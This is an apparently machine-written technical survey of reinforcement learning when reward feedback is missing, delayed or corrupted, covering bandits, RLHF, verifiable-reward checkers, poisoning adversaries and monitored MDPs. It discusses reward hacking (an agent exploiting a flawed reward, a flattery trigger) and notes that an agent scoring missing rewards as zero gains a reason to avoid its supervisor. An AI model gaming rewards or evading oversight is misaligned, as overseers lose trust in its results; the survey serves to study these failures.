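# Learning from training signals that are sometimes missing or adversarially corrupted

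## The learning problem and the ways feedback fails

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Much of the theory assumes that the score always arrives and is right, at least on average. Both assumptions fail in practice. Supervisors go home, sensors break, raters click through without reading, and attackers submit fake ratings. Sometimes the program itself finds a way to score well without doing the task. Researchers who study missing and corrupted feedback try to work out how much such a program can still learn, and what it would need to know about the failures to do so.

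Suppose a company runs an assistant program that answers customers' questions. In each round, the assistant answers a question, a supervisor marks the answer 1 for good or 0 for bad, and the assistant adjusts based on the mark. The true reward is the mark the company intends such an answer to get, and the observed reward is the mark the assistant receives. The two usually agree, but feedback fails in rounds where they differ or where the assistant receives no mark.

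### Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

In the simplest formal version, the assistant chooses from a fixed menu of answering styles without considering the question. This is called a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) sets out the basic model, which has K actions, or arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn independently from that arm's distribution, which the learner does not know. The learner sees only the chosen arm's reward, so it has to explore by trying arms that may be worse, as well as exploit what it already knows.

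Some bandit models let an adversary choose the rewards instead of drawing them from fixed distributions. The learner still sees those rewards correctly. Corruption is different because the adversary falsifies what the learner sees without changing the true rewards. Di and Gu (2026) study both at once in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*. They explain that corruption can't be treated as just another choice of rewards, because it can depend on which action the learner happened to draw and the learner is still evaluated on the true rewards.

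In a bandit problem, the agent's actions do not affect the situations it faces later. In a long support conversation they do. A clarifying question brings no immediate reward but puts the assistant in a better position two messages later. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, an average reward for each action in each state, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Learning means finding a policy with a high expected sum of discounted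 rewards.

Regret measures how much reward the learner gave up along the way. For bandits, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, define it as

$$R_T = \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( X_{k,t} - X_{I_t,t} \right),$$

where $X_{k,t}$ is the true reward of arm k in round t and $I_t$ is the arm that the learner pulled. If the best answering style earns 0.8 a round on average and the assistant sticks to one that earns 0.7, its regret after 10,000 rounds is about 1,000 and goes on growing in proportion to T. A learner whose regret grows like √T gives up something on the order of 100 over the same stretch, or 0.01 a round, and the loss per round keeps shrinking. That is roughly what "learning" means in this literature: regret that grows more slowly than T.

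With corrupted feedback, regret depends heavily on whether it is calculated from observed or true rewards. Suppose an attacker turns enough 0s into 1s to raise the weaker style's average mark from 0.7 to 0.9. An assistant that switches to that style has almost no regret on observed marks but linear regret on true ones. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) acknowledges that the corruption could be counted as part of the reward, but Wang and colleagues and Di and Gu both count true rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) do the same in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, where they compare the agent's expected true reward in an MDP with that of a policy that knows the environment in advance.

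### How language models learn from feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would like a response. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards higher scores. People never see most of these responses. Feedback can therefore go wrong both in the labels people give and in the reward model's predictions for responses nobody labelled. Lambert calls the resulting signal at best a proxy, and optimising it too hard makes the responses worse. Developers usually limit this by penalising the language model for drifting away from the model it started as.

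Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program called a checker. The checker compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with an answer key, or runs generated code against a set of tests, and returns 1 or 0. This is cheap and needs no human rater. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of how this method fails, though many developers had assumed it was hard to game. A checker that compares strings may give a false negative by rejecting "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and one that runs too few tests may give a false positive by passing a broken program.

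Many RLVR systems turn these verdicts into learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical language model. Older methods train a further network, about as large as the policy, to predict how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of responses to the same question (64 in the original experiments), scores them all, and works out the group's average score m and its standard deviation s. A response that scored r then gets the advantage

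$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

One wrong verdict can change the credit that correct responses receive. Suppose two of eight responses are correct. With a perfect checker, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the checker also accepts one wrong response, that response gets the full reward and its advantage rises to +1.29, while the advantage of each correct response falls by about a quarter, to +1.29. If the checker gives all eight the same verdict, right or wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

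### Why zero-mean noise is the easy case

Rewards are noisy even when nothing is broken. In standard models the noise is unbiased, so the observed rewards for an action scatter around the true average and the errors cancel over many observations. This kind of noise only slows learning. If single marks scatter by about 0.5, the average of 100 marks is off by about 0.05 and the average of 10,000 by about 0.005. The gap of 0.1 between the assistant's two styles is therefore hard to see at first but becomes clear as marks accumulate.

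Collecting more marks does not remove bias. Once the attacker has raised the weaker style to 0.9, the assistant is more confident in the wrong style after ten thousand marks than after a hundred. Everitt and colleagues give this as their reason for treating corruption as a harder problem than noise.

Bias does harm only when it differs between actions. A supervisor who adds the same amount to every mark doesn't change the ranking of the styles, and GRPO subtracts the constant along with the group mean. Careless marking does some harm, because it keeps the order of the styles but shrinks the gap between them. Suppose the supervisor passes 10% of bad answers and fails 20% of good ones, whatever the style. The average mark is then 0.1 + 0.7 × (true average), so the two styles come out at 0.66 and 0.59 instead of 0.8 and 0.7. The gap is multiplied by 0.7, which is Youden's index for this supervisor,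 and the assistant needs roughly twice as many marks to detect it. If the assistant knows both error rates, it can subtract 0.1 and divide by 0.7 to get an unbiased estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to a vision model that judges whether a software agent finished its task. The correction works only if the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer was good.

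### Four questions about a failure

Papers in this area assume quite different failures, and a guarantee against one may be worthless against another. Four questions separate most of them.

A feedback failure can be flagged, meaning the assistant knows that feedback is missing, or silent. When the supervisor is away, the failure is flagged because no mark arrives, which is usually written ⊥. Kazemipour and colleagues give human time limits and hardware faults as causes, and stress that the task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same marks if present. In their monitored MDPs, they assume that the true reward may be hidden but is never falsified. A silent failure delivers a number that looks like any other. Recording a number when feedback is missing can turn a flagged failure into a silent one. For example, the training program can detect when a language model's response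 hits the length limit before reaching an answer. Gupta and Joshi note that if the program records a 0 anyway, the penalty acts as reward noise.

Computer scientists have long made the same distinction for machines that fail. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* describes a fail-stop processor as one that halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors might see. A Byzantine processor may do anything, including sending plausible but false messages. Schneider's tutorial *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* gives protocols for both kinds of failure.

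Tolerating wrong marks takes more supervisors than tolerating missing ones. Suppose several supervisors mark the same answer, at most one can fail, and all those who have not failed agree. If a failed supervisor sends nothing, two supervisors are enough, because at least one mark arrives and any mark that arrives is right. If a failed supervisor sends a wrong mark, two are too few, because the assistant sees a 1 and a 0 and cannot tell which to believe. With three, the two working supervisors outvote the failed one. In general, tolerating f failures takes f + 1 supervisors if the failures are flagged, as a missing mark is, and 2f + 1 if they are silent, as a wrong mark is. Two supervisors can still detect one silent failure, since their disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, and the assistant can then discard the marks and treat the round as missing. These results depend on the limit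 on how many supervisors fail. If supervisors share their mistakes, adding more helps little. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading AI judges together provided about two effective votes.

Feedback may fail at random, or the failure may depend on the state of the world or on what the agent does. As an example of dependence on state, Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum whenever the robot stands there. The failure depends on the agent's action when an answer gets a generous mark because it opens with flattery. These two cases are hard to separate, because a robot that can walk to the shower can choose to cause the error. Gupta and Joshi accordingly ask whether the policy can learn to produce the trigger. Missing feedback can also depend on the agent's actions. If the supervisor skips long answers,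 whether the assistant gets a mark depends on how much it writes.

Papers limit the amount of corruption in different ways. Bandit papers usually give the adversary a budget C for the whole run, so that the absolute changes to the rewards add up to at most C. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to preference labels, with C capping the number of flips. Other work fixes a corruption fraction ε, which can mean two different things. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), with probability ε the reward at each step comes from a distribution the adversary chooses, and otherwise it comes from the true distribution. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary corrupt the observed next state. In both papers, the adversary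 controls the corrupted values but not which steps are corrupted. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024), the attacker inspects a finished dataset of N comparisons and rewrites any εN of them, which is considerably worse for the learner because the attacker also chooses which data to corrupt.

The longer training runs, the stricter a fixed C becomes relative to a fixed ε. A budget of C = 100 is 1% of the largest possible total change over 10,000 rounds but only 0.01% over a million, while ε = 0.01 allows about 10,000 corrupted rounds in that million. Sometimes neither limit is plausible. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true reward never differ by more than a small amount, but rejected this because every example they cared about violates it. They instead limit the number of corrupt states and do not limit the size of the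 error in each.

**Does the adversary move before or after the learner acts?** Di and Gu call an adversary weak if it must choose its corruption for every action before the learner draws one, and strong if it sees the drawn action first. (Wang and colleagues call the weak one "medium".) The order affects how much corruption an attack requires. Suppose the adversary wants the assistant's best style to look bad. A strong adversary needs to corrupt the style's mark only in rounds where the assistant uses it. Since the assistant soon stops using that style, the total corruption can be as low as the order of log T, depending on the algorithm. A weak adversary has to corrupt the mark in all T rounds, because it cannot know when the assistant will use the style.

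An adversary that moves second can also defeat randomisation, the bandit learner's usual protection. An algorithm that tries some style one time in a hundred typically multiplies the mark by 100 when it does, to make up for the rounds it missed. A strong adversary can wait for those rounds, and each unit of its budget then shifts the estimate by 100. Under a weak adversary, the multiplier and the small probability cancel on average. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues that the strong model is more realistic because a malicious user of a recommender system sees the recommendation before giving false feedback.

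### Where the familiar failures fall

| Failure | Flagged? | Depends on | Plausible limit | Adversary's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Yes | Time of day, or the agent's choice of action | None on how often; marks that arrive are right | No adversary |
| Sensor fault | Yes if the sensor goes dead, no if it sticks at a value | State | Number of faulty states, not size of error | No adversary |
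| Careless rater | No | Mostly chance | Error rates, or a fraction ε | No adversary |
| Fake ratings and click fraud | No | Attacker's choice | Budget C | Usually after the action |
| Poisoned dataset | No | Attacker's choice | Fraction ε of the data | After seeing the whole dataset |
| Reward hacking | No | The agent's own action | None | No outside adversary |

Some of these placements are rough. Careless raters, for example, may well make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, and then their errors are not random in the sense the correction above requires. A guarantee against adversaries can also be useful when there is no adversary. A bound that holds for the worst choice of corrupted rounds also holds for a broken sensor that stays within the budget, though it may be far too pessimistic.

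The reward hacking row is awkward because ε changes as the agent learns. The reward is flawed from the start, and training leads the agent to exploit the flaw. Suppose one in a hundred of the assistant's answers wins a 1 that it does not deserve. An audit before training would put ε at 0.01. But those answers score well, so training makes them more common, and by the end nearly every answer may be of that kind. By then ε has risen to almost 1 and the total corruption grows with T, although nobody has tampered with the supervisor or the marks. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a boat-racing game, in which a trained agent circled a small lagoon hitting the same targets, collected a high observed reward, and lost every race.

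## Online learning when feedback is missing, delayed or selective

A supervisor who leaves some answers unmarked does less harm than a dishonest one, because every mark that arrives is correct. The remaining harm depends on why marks are missing, and is mildest when they are missing by chance. Suppose the supervisor reads each answer with probability p, regardless of its style or quality, and the assistant knows p.

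### Dividing by the probability of feedback

Let r be the true mark for an answer. The assistant can estimate it in every round, including the rounds with no mark, by

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} r/p & \text{if the mark arrives,} \\ 0 & \text{if it is missing } (\perp). \end{cases}$$

The average value of this estimate is p × (r/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = r, so it is unbiased. Statisticians call the method importance weighting. With p = 0.1, each mark that arrives is multiplied by ten.

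The drawback of this estimate is its variance. The average of the squared estimate is p × (r/p)² = r²/p, so the variance is r²(1 − p)/p. For a mark of 1 and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3, although the mark itself does not vary.

To see what this variance does to regret, take a generous version of the problem in which a supervisor who reads a question also works out how each of the K answering styles would have done. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games*, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi published in 2006, analyses an algorithm for this setting. It works with losses, which here are one minus the mark. Each style starts with weight 1, and the assistant picks a style with probability proportional to its weight. After each round it multiplies the weight of every style by $e^{-\eta \hat\ell}$, where $\hat\ell$ is the style's estimated loss (again divided by p, or 0 if no mark arrived)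 and η sets how fast the weights move. The expected regret over T rounds is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2p}.$$

The first term is large when the weights move too slowly. The second comes from the variance of the estimates and is large when the weights respond too strongly to noise. The best choice of η makes the two terms equal and gives a bound of $\sqrt{2T\ln K/p}$. With every mark present the bound is $\sqrt{2T\ln K}$, so missing marks raise it by a factor of √(1/p), which is 2 when the supervisor reads a quarter of the answers.

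In a bandit problem, a style's mark can also be missing because the assistant used another style. The assistant therefore divides each mark by p times the probability of choosing that style. *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu and Zhao, 2020) describes dividing by the choice probability, which gives regret of order √(KT) instead of √(T log K). Randomly missing marks raise this to about √(KT/p). No algorithm can avoid the extra factor of 1/√p in the worst case. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) gives a lower bound of 0.04·T·√(αK/n) for any bandit strategy that observes n losses, where α reflects how much the losses vary. Setting n = pT gives the same growth in K, T and p.

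If p never changes, the assistant can skip the division and average the marks that arrive. The division matters when p is correlated with the marks. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an average mark of 0.9, and the supervisor reads 50% of them. The other half are hard, with an average mark of 0.5, and the supervisor reads 10%. The marks that arrive average 0.83, but the true average is 0.7. Dividing each mark by the p for its round recovers 0.7, provided the assistant knows that p.

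### Choosing when to ask

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, let the learner decide when to ask for feedback, up to a limit. The assistant answers T questions and may ask the supervisor about at most m of them. When it asks, it again learns how well each style would have done.

The algorithm in the textbook leaves the timing to a biased coin. In each round the assistant picks a style according to the weights and then tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability m/T. On heads it asks, divides the losses by m/T and updates the weights. On tails it leaves them alone. This is the previous algorithm with p = m/T, so its expected regret is at most

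$$T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln K}{m}}.$$

For two styles and 10,000 questions, the bound is 118 if the assistant asks every time and 1,177 if it asks 100 times. The bound divided by T depends on m but not on T, so 10,000 marks support the same accuracy per answer whether the assistant handles 100,000 questions or a million. The coin may come up heads slightly more than m times, but a somewhat smaller probability of heads fixes that.

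The assistant tosses a coin to decide when to ask for a mark because an adversary could predict a fixed schedule, such as asking every hundredth time. The adversary could then make those rounds misleading and choose the outcomes of the other rounds freely. A "lazy" version of the assistant keeps its current style until the next mark, so it switches at most as often as it asks. The same bound holds for this version if the adversary fixed all the outcomes in advance.

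The textbook also shows that no other way of using m questions does much better. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the first is right with probability either 1/2 + 1/(4√m) or 1/2 − 1/(4√m) in every round. With m labels, any learner will misidentify which case holds at least 28% of the time. Each round in which it picks the worse answer adds 1/(2√m) to the regret on average, so regret is at least 0.14·T/√m.

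This worst case is a near-tie, and many real choices are less close. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven study a learner that predicts a yes-or-no sequence from the advice of several experts and requests labels mainly when the experts disagree. If one expert is clearly better on average, roughly √T labels are enough over T rounds, or about 100 in 10,000. In the worst case, the method still requests enough labels to keep the optimal regret.

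### When information has a price

Asking was limited above, but it did not spoil the answer. Often it does, as when the assistant can learn the right answer only by handing the customer over to the supervisor. Suppose each question has two candidate answers, A and B, exactly one of which is right:

| Action | Loss if A is right | Loss if B is right | What the assistant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send A | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
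| Send B | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| Hand over | 1 | 1 | Which answer was right |

This is a version of an example in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. If the assistant hands over m times in T rounds, the handovers add regret of order m, and what it still doesn't know adds about T/√m. The sum is smallest when m is about T^(2/3), so regret also grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a regret of √T. The textbook gives a matching lower bound. Kazemipour and colleagues' monitored MDPs raise a similar trade-off in environments with states.

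Without the third action, the assistant never gets any feedback, whichever answer it sends. If an adversary tosses a coin at the start to decide which answer will be right in every round, the assistant is wrong half the time on average. The best fixed action is never wrong, so the expected regret is T/2.

Both are games of partial monitoring, a general model of learning from indirect feedback. A game consists of two tables that the learner knows in advance. One gives the loss for each action and outcome, and the other gives the symbol the learner sees. The learner does not see the loss itself unless the symbol happens to reveal it. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, sort games with finitely many actions and outcomes into four classes by how fast regret must grow in the worst case:

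| Regret | What the feedback allows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | One action is best whatever happens, so there is nothing to learn | Any game with one such action |
| About √T | Using two competing actions is enough to compare them | Bandits |
| T^(2/3) | The comparison needs some other, worse action | The game above |
| T | No combination of actions allows the comparison | The game above without handing over |

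More exactly, two actions compete if they tie for best under some mix of outcomes and no third action separates them. When the learner uses an action, it sees each symbol with some frequency. A game belongs to the √T class if, for every competing pair, the difference in average loss is a weighted sum of the symbol frequencies for those two actions (and any others that are best whenever both are). If every pair has such a sum but some sums also need symbols from other actions, regret grows like T^(2/3). If some pair has no such sum, the learner cannot estimate that pair's difference in loss. No finite game has a regret rate between those of the classes, such as T^0.6.

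A game can fall in the √T class even when only one action gives feedback. In apple tasting, a grower can check an apple only by cutting it open, which makes it unsaleable, so the grower learns whether an apple was rotten only after rejecting it. This resembles the handover game, but rejecting is itself one of the two competing actions. When selling and rejecting are nearly tied, rejecting an apple to check it adds almost no loss, and when they are far apart, a few checks are enough to tell which is better. Handing over, by contrast, loses at least half a point more than the better answer even when A and B are tied.

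Conversely, a game can be hopeless even when the learner can identify most outcomes. Bartók and colleagues give an example with six outcomes. The first action has losses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second has them in reverse. The learner can identify each of the first four outcomes, but outcomes five and six produce the same symbol. Suppose outcome one occurs 45% of the time and the ambiguous symbol appears the rest of the time. If that symbol always stands for outcome five, the first action is better by 0.6 a round on average. If it always stands for outcome six, the second is better by 0.5. The learner can't distinguish the two cases, so in at least one of them its average loss must exceed the better action's by at least 0.27 a round, however long it plays.

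Dynamic pricing is a commercial example of the T^(2/3) class. A seller names a price and learns only whether the customer bought, not the most the customer would have paid. Sales at two neighbouring prices are enough to compare those prices, but comparing prices further apart also requires trying the prices between them.

The 2013 result for games against an adversary did not cover those with duplicate actions or actions that at best tie with another. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2019) completed the classification and corrected errors in earlier proofs. The growth rate for a new finite game can now mostly be found by checking which condition the game meets. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) applies this method to systems that rank items.

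### Late marks

A mark that arrives late costs less than one that never arrives, at least while the delay is short. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, give the standard rate when every mark arrives d rounds late. Leaving out logarithmic factors, regret grows like

$$\sqrt{(K+d)\,T},$$

and no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. When delays vary, the delay term dT becomes the total delay D. Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin (2019), in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays*, prove a bound of order √((KT + D) ln K).

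Under the square root, losing marks multiplies KT by 1/p, whereas a delay of d rounds adds dT. With ten styles, a one-round delay raises the rate by only 5% and a ten-round delay by 41%. Delay matters even less if each style's average mark stays fixed, because the assistant is never more than d marks behind, whereas the number of marks lost for good grows with T. The bound above is higher because it allows the rewards to change while the assistant waits. In that model, with ten styles, waiting 1,000 rounds for every mark raises the rate about as much as losing 99% of them.

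A few very late marks need not add much regret, however, because the assistant can ignore them. Suppose that in 10,000 rounds with two styles, 20 marks each arrive 5,000 rounds late. They add 100,000 to D, which is five times KT. Thune and colleagues' algorithm skips rounds with excessive delays, and each skipped round adds at most 1 to the regret, so skipping these 20 adds at most 20. To choose the cut-off without advance knowledge, the algorithm must be given each round's delay when it acts.

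Early signs of the outcome can also make up for some of the delay. A click on an advertisement often comes before a purchase, and a customer who closes the chat at once may be satisfied. Esposito and colleagues model each sign as one of S possible states, which the learner sees immediately. If the relation between state and final loss is random but stable, the rate improves to √((K + min(S, d))T). With ten styles, a delay of 100 rounds and three possible signs, this is about a third of the rate without signs. If an adversary can change what the signs mean from round to round, the signs do not improve the worst-case rate.

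All of this assumes that the assistant can tell a late mark from a bad one. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) studies the case where it can't. The assistant sees a 0 until the reward arrives, so a 0 may be the real reward or a placeholder for one still to come. This makes a style look worse than it is when its customers respond slowly. Suppose a style worth 0.8 has received half its marks so far, and a style worth 0.7 has received 90% of them. If the missing marks count as zeros, the better style scores 0.40 and the other scores 0.63. Dividing each score by the share of marks that should have arrived by now corrects this, if the assistant knows that share for each style.

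### When silence depends on satisfaction

That paper draws each arm's reward and delay independently of each other. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021) allows them to be dependent, and also allows infinite delays, where the feedback never arrives. Whether a customer responds can then depend on what they would have said, as may happen when users of a deployed assistant decide whether to rate an answer.

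Suppose the assistant sends each of two replies to 1,000 users. Reply A satisfies 70% of them and reply B satisfies 60%. For A, 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users give feedback. For B, 20% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users do.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 700 | 600 |
| Responses from satisfied users | 70 | 120 |
| Dissatisfied users | 300 | 400 |
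| Responses from dissatisfied users | 60 | 40 |
| Satisfied share of responses | 70/130 = 54% | 120/160 = 75% |

The assistant estimates that B is much better and loses 0.1 per round for as long as it acts on that estimate. This happens even though every response is honest and the assistant has a complete record of which users stayed silent.

Dividing by each reply's response rate corrects the scores if that rate depends only on the reply. If 10% of A's users and 20% of B's responded whether satisfied or not, for instance, the assistant would receive 70 and 120 satisfied responses, and dividing by 0.10 and 0.20 would recover 700 and 600. In the example, though, the rate also depends on satisfaction. The overall response rates are 13% for A and 16% for B, and dividing A's 70 satisfied responses out of 1,000 users by 0.13 gives 54% again. The assistant has to divide each count by the response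 rate for that kind of user instead. For A, this gives 70/0.10 = 700 satisfied users and 60/0.20 = 300 dissatisfied ones. For B, it gives 120/0.20 = 600 and 40/0.10 = 400, so the corrected scores are the true ones, 70% for A and 60% for B.

Instead of all four rates, the assistant can use one ratio for each reply, the response rate of dissatisfied users divided by that of satisfied users. For A that ratio is 2, so multiplying the observed odds of 70 to 60 by 2 gives the true odds of 7 to 3. If the ratio were the same for both replies, the assistant would rank them correctly even without knowing it. For example, if dissatisfied users were twice as likely to respond to either reply, A would score 54% and B 43%, which are both too low but in the right order.

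The assistant cannot work out these ratios from responses alone, because it never learns whether silent users were satisfied. It can sometimes catch a wrong guess. If it assumed that 10% of satisfied users and 15% of dissatisfied users responded for A, it would estimate 700 + 400 = 1,100 users, when there were only 1,000. But rates of 14% and 12% would pass this check even if they were wrong, and would put satisfaction at 50%. Without any assumption about the silent users, true satisfaction could be anywhere from 7% to 94% for A and from 12% to 96% for B. Partial monitoring calls this a hopeless game, because the feedback can be identical whether A or B is better.

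The problem can be solved with another source of feedback whose gaps are unrelated to satisfaction. The supervisor could choose conversations by coin toss, regardless of who responded, and judge whether each user was satisfied. Every conversation then has the same known probability of being judged, so simple weighting works again. If the judgements are correct, about 200 for each reply would make the true gap of 0.1 equal to roughly two standard errors.

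## Reinforcement learning when rewards are sometimes hidden

In a longer task, unlike in a bandit problem, the assistant's actions can affect whether its later answers get marked. For example, it might move a conversation to a channel the supervisor reads, or finish it before the supervisor returns. It therefore has to plan for whether it will get feedback as well as for reward.

### Paying to see a reward

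The simplest version lets the agent buy any reward it wants to see. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, add a fixed query cost c to an ordinary bandit or MDP. At each step the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to look at the reward. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, write the total return as

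$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \left( r_t - i_t\, c \right),$$

where $i_t$ is 1 if the agent looks and 0 if it doesn't. The reward $r_t$ counts either way. Their example is a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each patient. If the treatments look almost equally good after 200 patients, another evaluation may not be worth the money.

The bandit version, like the handover game, belongs to the class of partial monitoring games with T^(2/3) regret, because the learner loses c for each mark even when two styles are nearly tied.

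The best strategy for such a bandit is to look for a while and then stop for good. A learner that doesn't look has the same information in the next round and one fewer round in which to use it, so looking can only have become less worthwhile. Deciding when to stop is hard because one more mark rarely changes which style looks best, so a learner that values marks one at a time stops too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many marks in a row it would take to change which style looks best, and compare their total cost with the expected loss from committing now. If ten marks at a cost of 2 each might reverse a choice that would otherwise lose 50 over the remaining rounds, the learner keeps looking. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the other algorithms, but its performance held up better when the query cost changed.

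In an MDP, some rewards are not worth observing, however small the penalty for observing them. Schulze and Evans describe a chain of states in which the agent has a choice only near the end. It will collect the earlier rewards whatever it does, so it should observe only the rewards for the actions it chooses between. If the choice comes at the start instead, the best choice depends on every later reward, so the agent should observe them all. The agent can also learn, without penalty, how its actions change the state, and then use that knowledge to decide which rewards to observe.

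All of this assumes that the agent can always see the current reward immediately by accepting a penalty. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that an agent can rarely guarantee this with a single yes-or-no action. For example, the supervisor may be out of the office, or the agent may have to call them first and get no answer.

### Monitored Markov decision processes

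Parisi and colleagues put these complications into a second process, the monitor, which runs alongside the environment. The agent sees the state of both and acts on both at every step. For the assistant, the two might look like this:

| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| State | The conversation so far, $s^E$ | Whether the supervisor is at their desk, $s^M$ |
| Action | The message the assistant sends, $a^E$ | Whether it asks for a mark, $a^M$ |
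| Next state depends on | $s^E$ and $a^E$ | All four: $s^E$, $a^E$, $s^M$ and $a^M$ |
| Reward | The mark the message deserves, $r^E$ | The cost of the supervisor's time, $r^M$ |

The next monitor state can depend on the environment because the agent's actions in its task may affect who is watching. For example, an angry customer might bring the supervisor to the desk. The monitor reward is usually a penalty, but it doesn't have to be.

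The agent always sees $r^M$ but never sees $r^E$ directly. Instead it sees

$$\hat r^E_t \sim \mathcal{M}\left(r^E_t,\, s^M_t,\, a^M_t\right),$$

where the monitor function $\mathcal{M}$ returns either a number or ⊥. The full model, called a monitored MDP or Mon-MDP, consists of the states, actions, transition rules and rewards of both processes, together with $\mathcal{M}$ and the discount factor γ. An ordinary MDP is the special case with one monitor state, one monitor action, no monitor reward and $\hat r^E = r^E$ at every step.

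This definition allows the monitor to return a false reward, but the algorithms and proofs below assume a truthful monitor, for which $\hat r^E_t$ is either $r^E_t$ or ⊥.

The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\left(r^E_t + r^M_t\right),$$

which uses the true environment reward, including every reward the agent never sees. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody tells the robot off, but the spill is as bad as it would have been with the owner watching. The goal therefore gives the robot no reason to avoid its owner or damage a sensor. An agent that records ⊥ as 0 does have such a reason, because a message that deserves −1 then looks better when the supervisor is away.

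One could instead describe the spill as an MDP with a delayed reward, where the punishment comes when the owner finds the wet floor. But the state would then have to record everything the owner might later judge.

### Why optimism fails

Most methods for efficient exploration rely on optimism. The agent overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried and takes whichever action looks best. Either the action turns out well, or the agent lowers its estimate and tries something else. It learns something in both cases, as long as it sees the reward.

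Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* how this fails in a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts next to the small coin. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button to turn on a monitor, and each step with the monitor on subtracts 1 from its total reward.

Suppose the small coin is worth 1 and is one step away, the large coin is worth 10 and is eight steps away, and γ is 0.9. From the start, the large coin is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8, so the best policy is to walk right without touching the button. An optimistic agent that initially values both coins at 10 compares 10 for going left with 4.8 for going right. Pushing the button first would only reduce either value. So the agent goes left, earns 1 but sees ⊥, leaves its estimate at 10, and does the same in the next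 episode. Raising the initial estimates doesn't help, because it raises both equally. Frequent visible rewards elsewhere in the corridor don't help either, because the agent still has no reason to push the button.

Other standard methods fail in a similar way. Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the environment at random and acts as well as possible in it, but the best behavior in every version is never to press the button. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by trial and error. Looking at a reward is always worth c less than taking the same action without looking, so Q-learning learns never to look.

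Schulze and Evans' program plans by simulating many possible futures, including the rewards the agent might see and how it would then change its behavior. An existing planner of this kind looked at rewards far too rarely. Its simulated agent didn't use the rewards it saw, so looking appeared to have no benefit. The real agent therefore seldom looked, which left the simulated agent with little to learn from. Schulze and Evans fixed this by letting the simulated agent learn during the simulation. Their planner came close to optimal on small problems, though they also found obstacles to using it on larger ones.

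Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling use a simpler rule, called Directed Exploration-Exploitation. At step t, the agent finds the combination of state and action (for environment and monitor together) that it has tried least often. If log t divided by the number of times it has tried that combination exceeds a threshold, the agent heads for it. Otherwise, the agent takes the action that currently looks best. "Collect the large coin with the monitor on" is one of these combinations, so the agent eventually tries it even if it looks unattractive. The method converges to an optimal policy if the monitor is truthful, the agent can reach every combination from every other, and every reward is visible in at least one combination.

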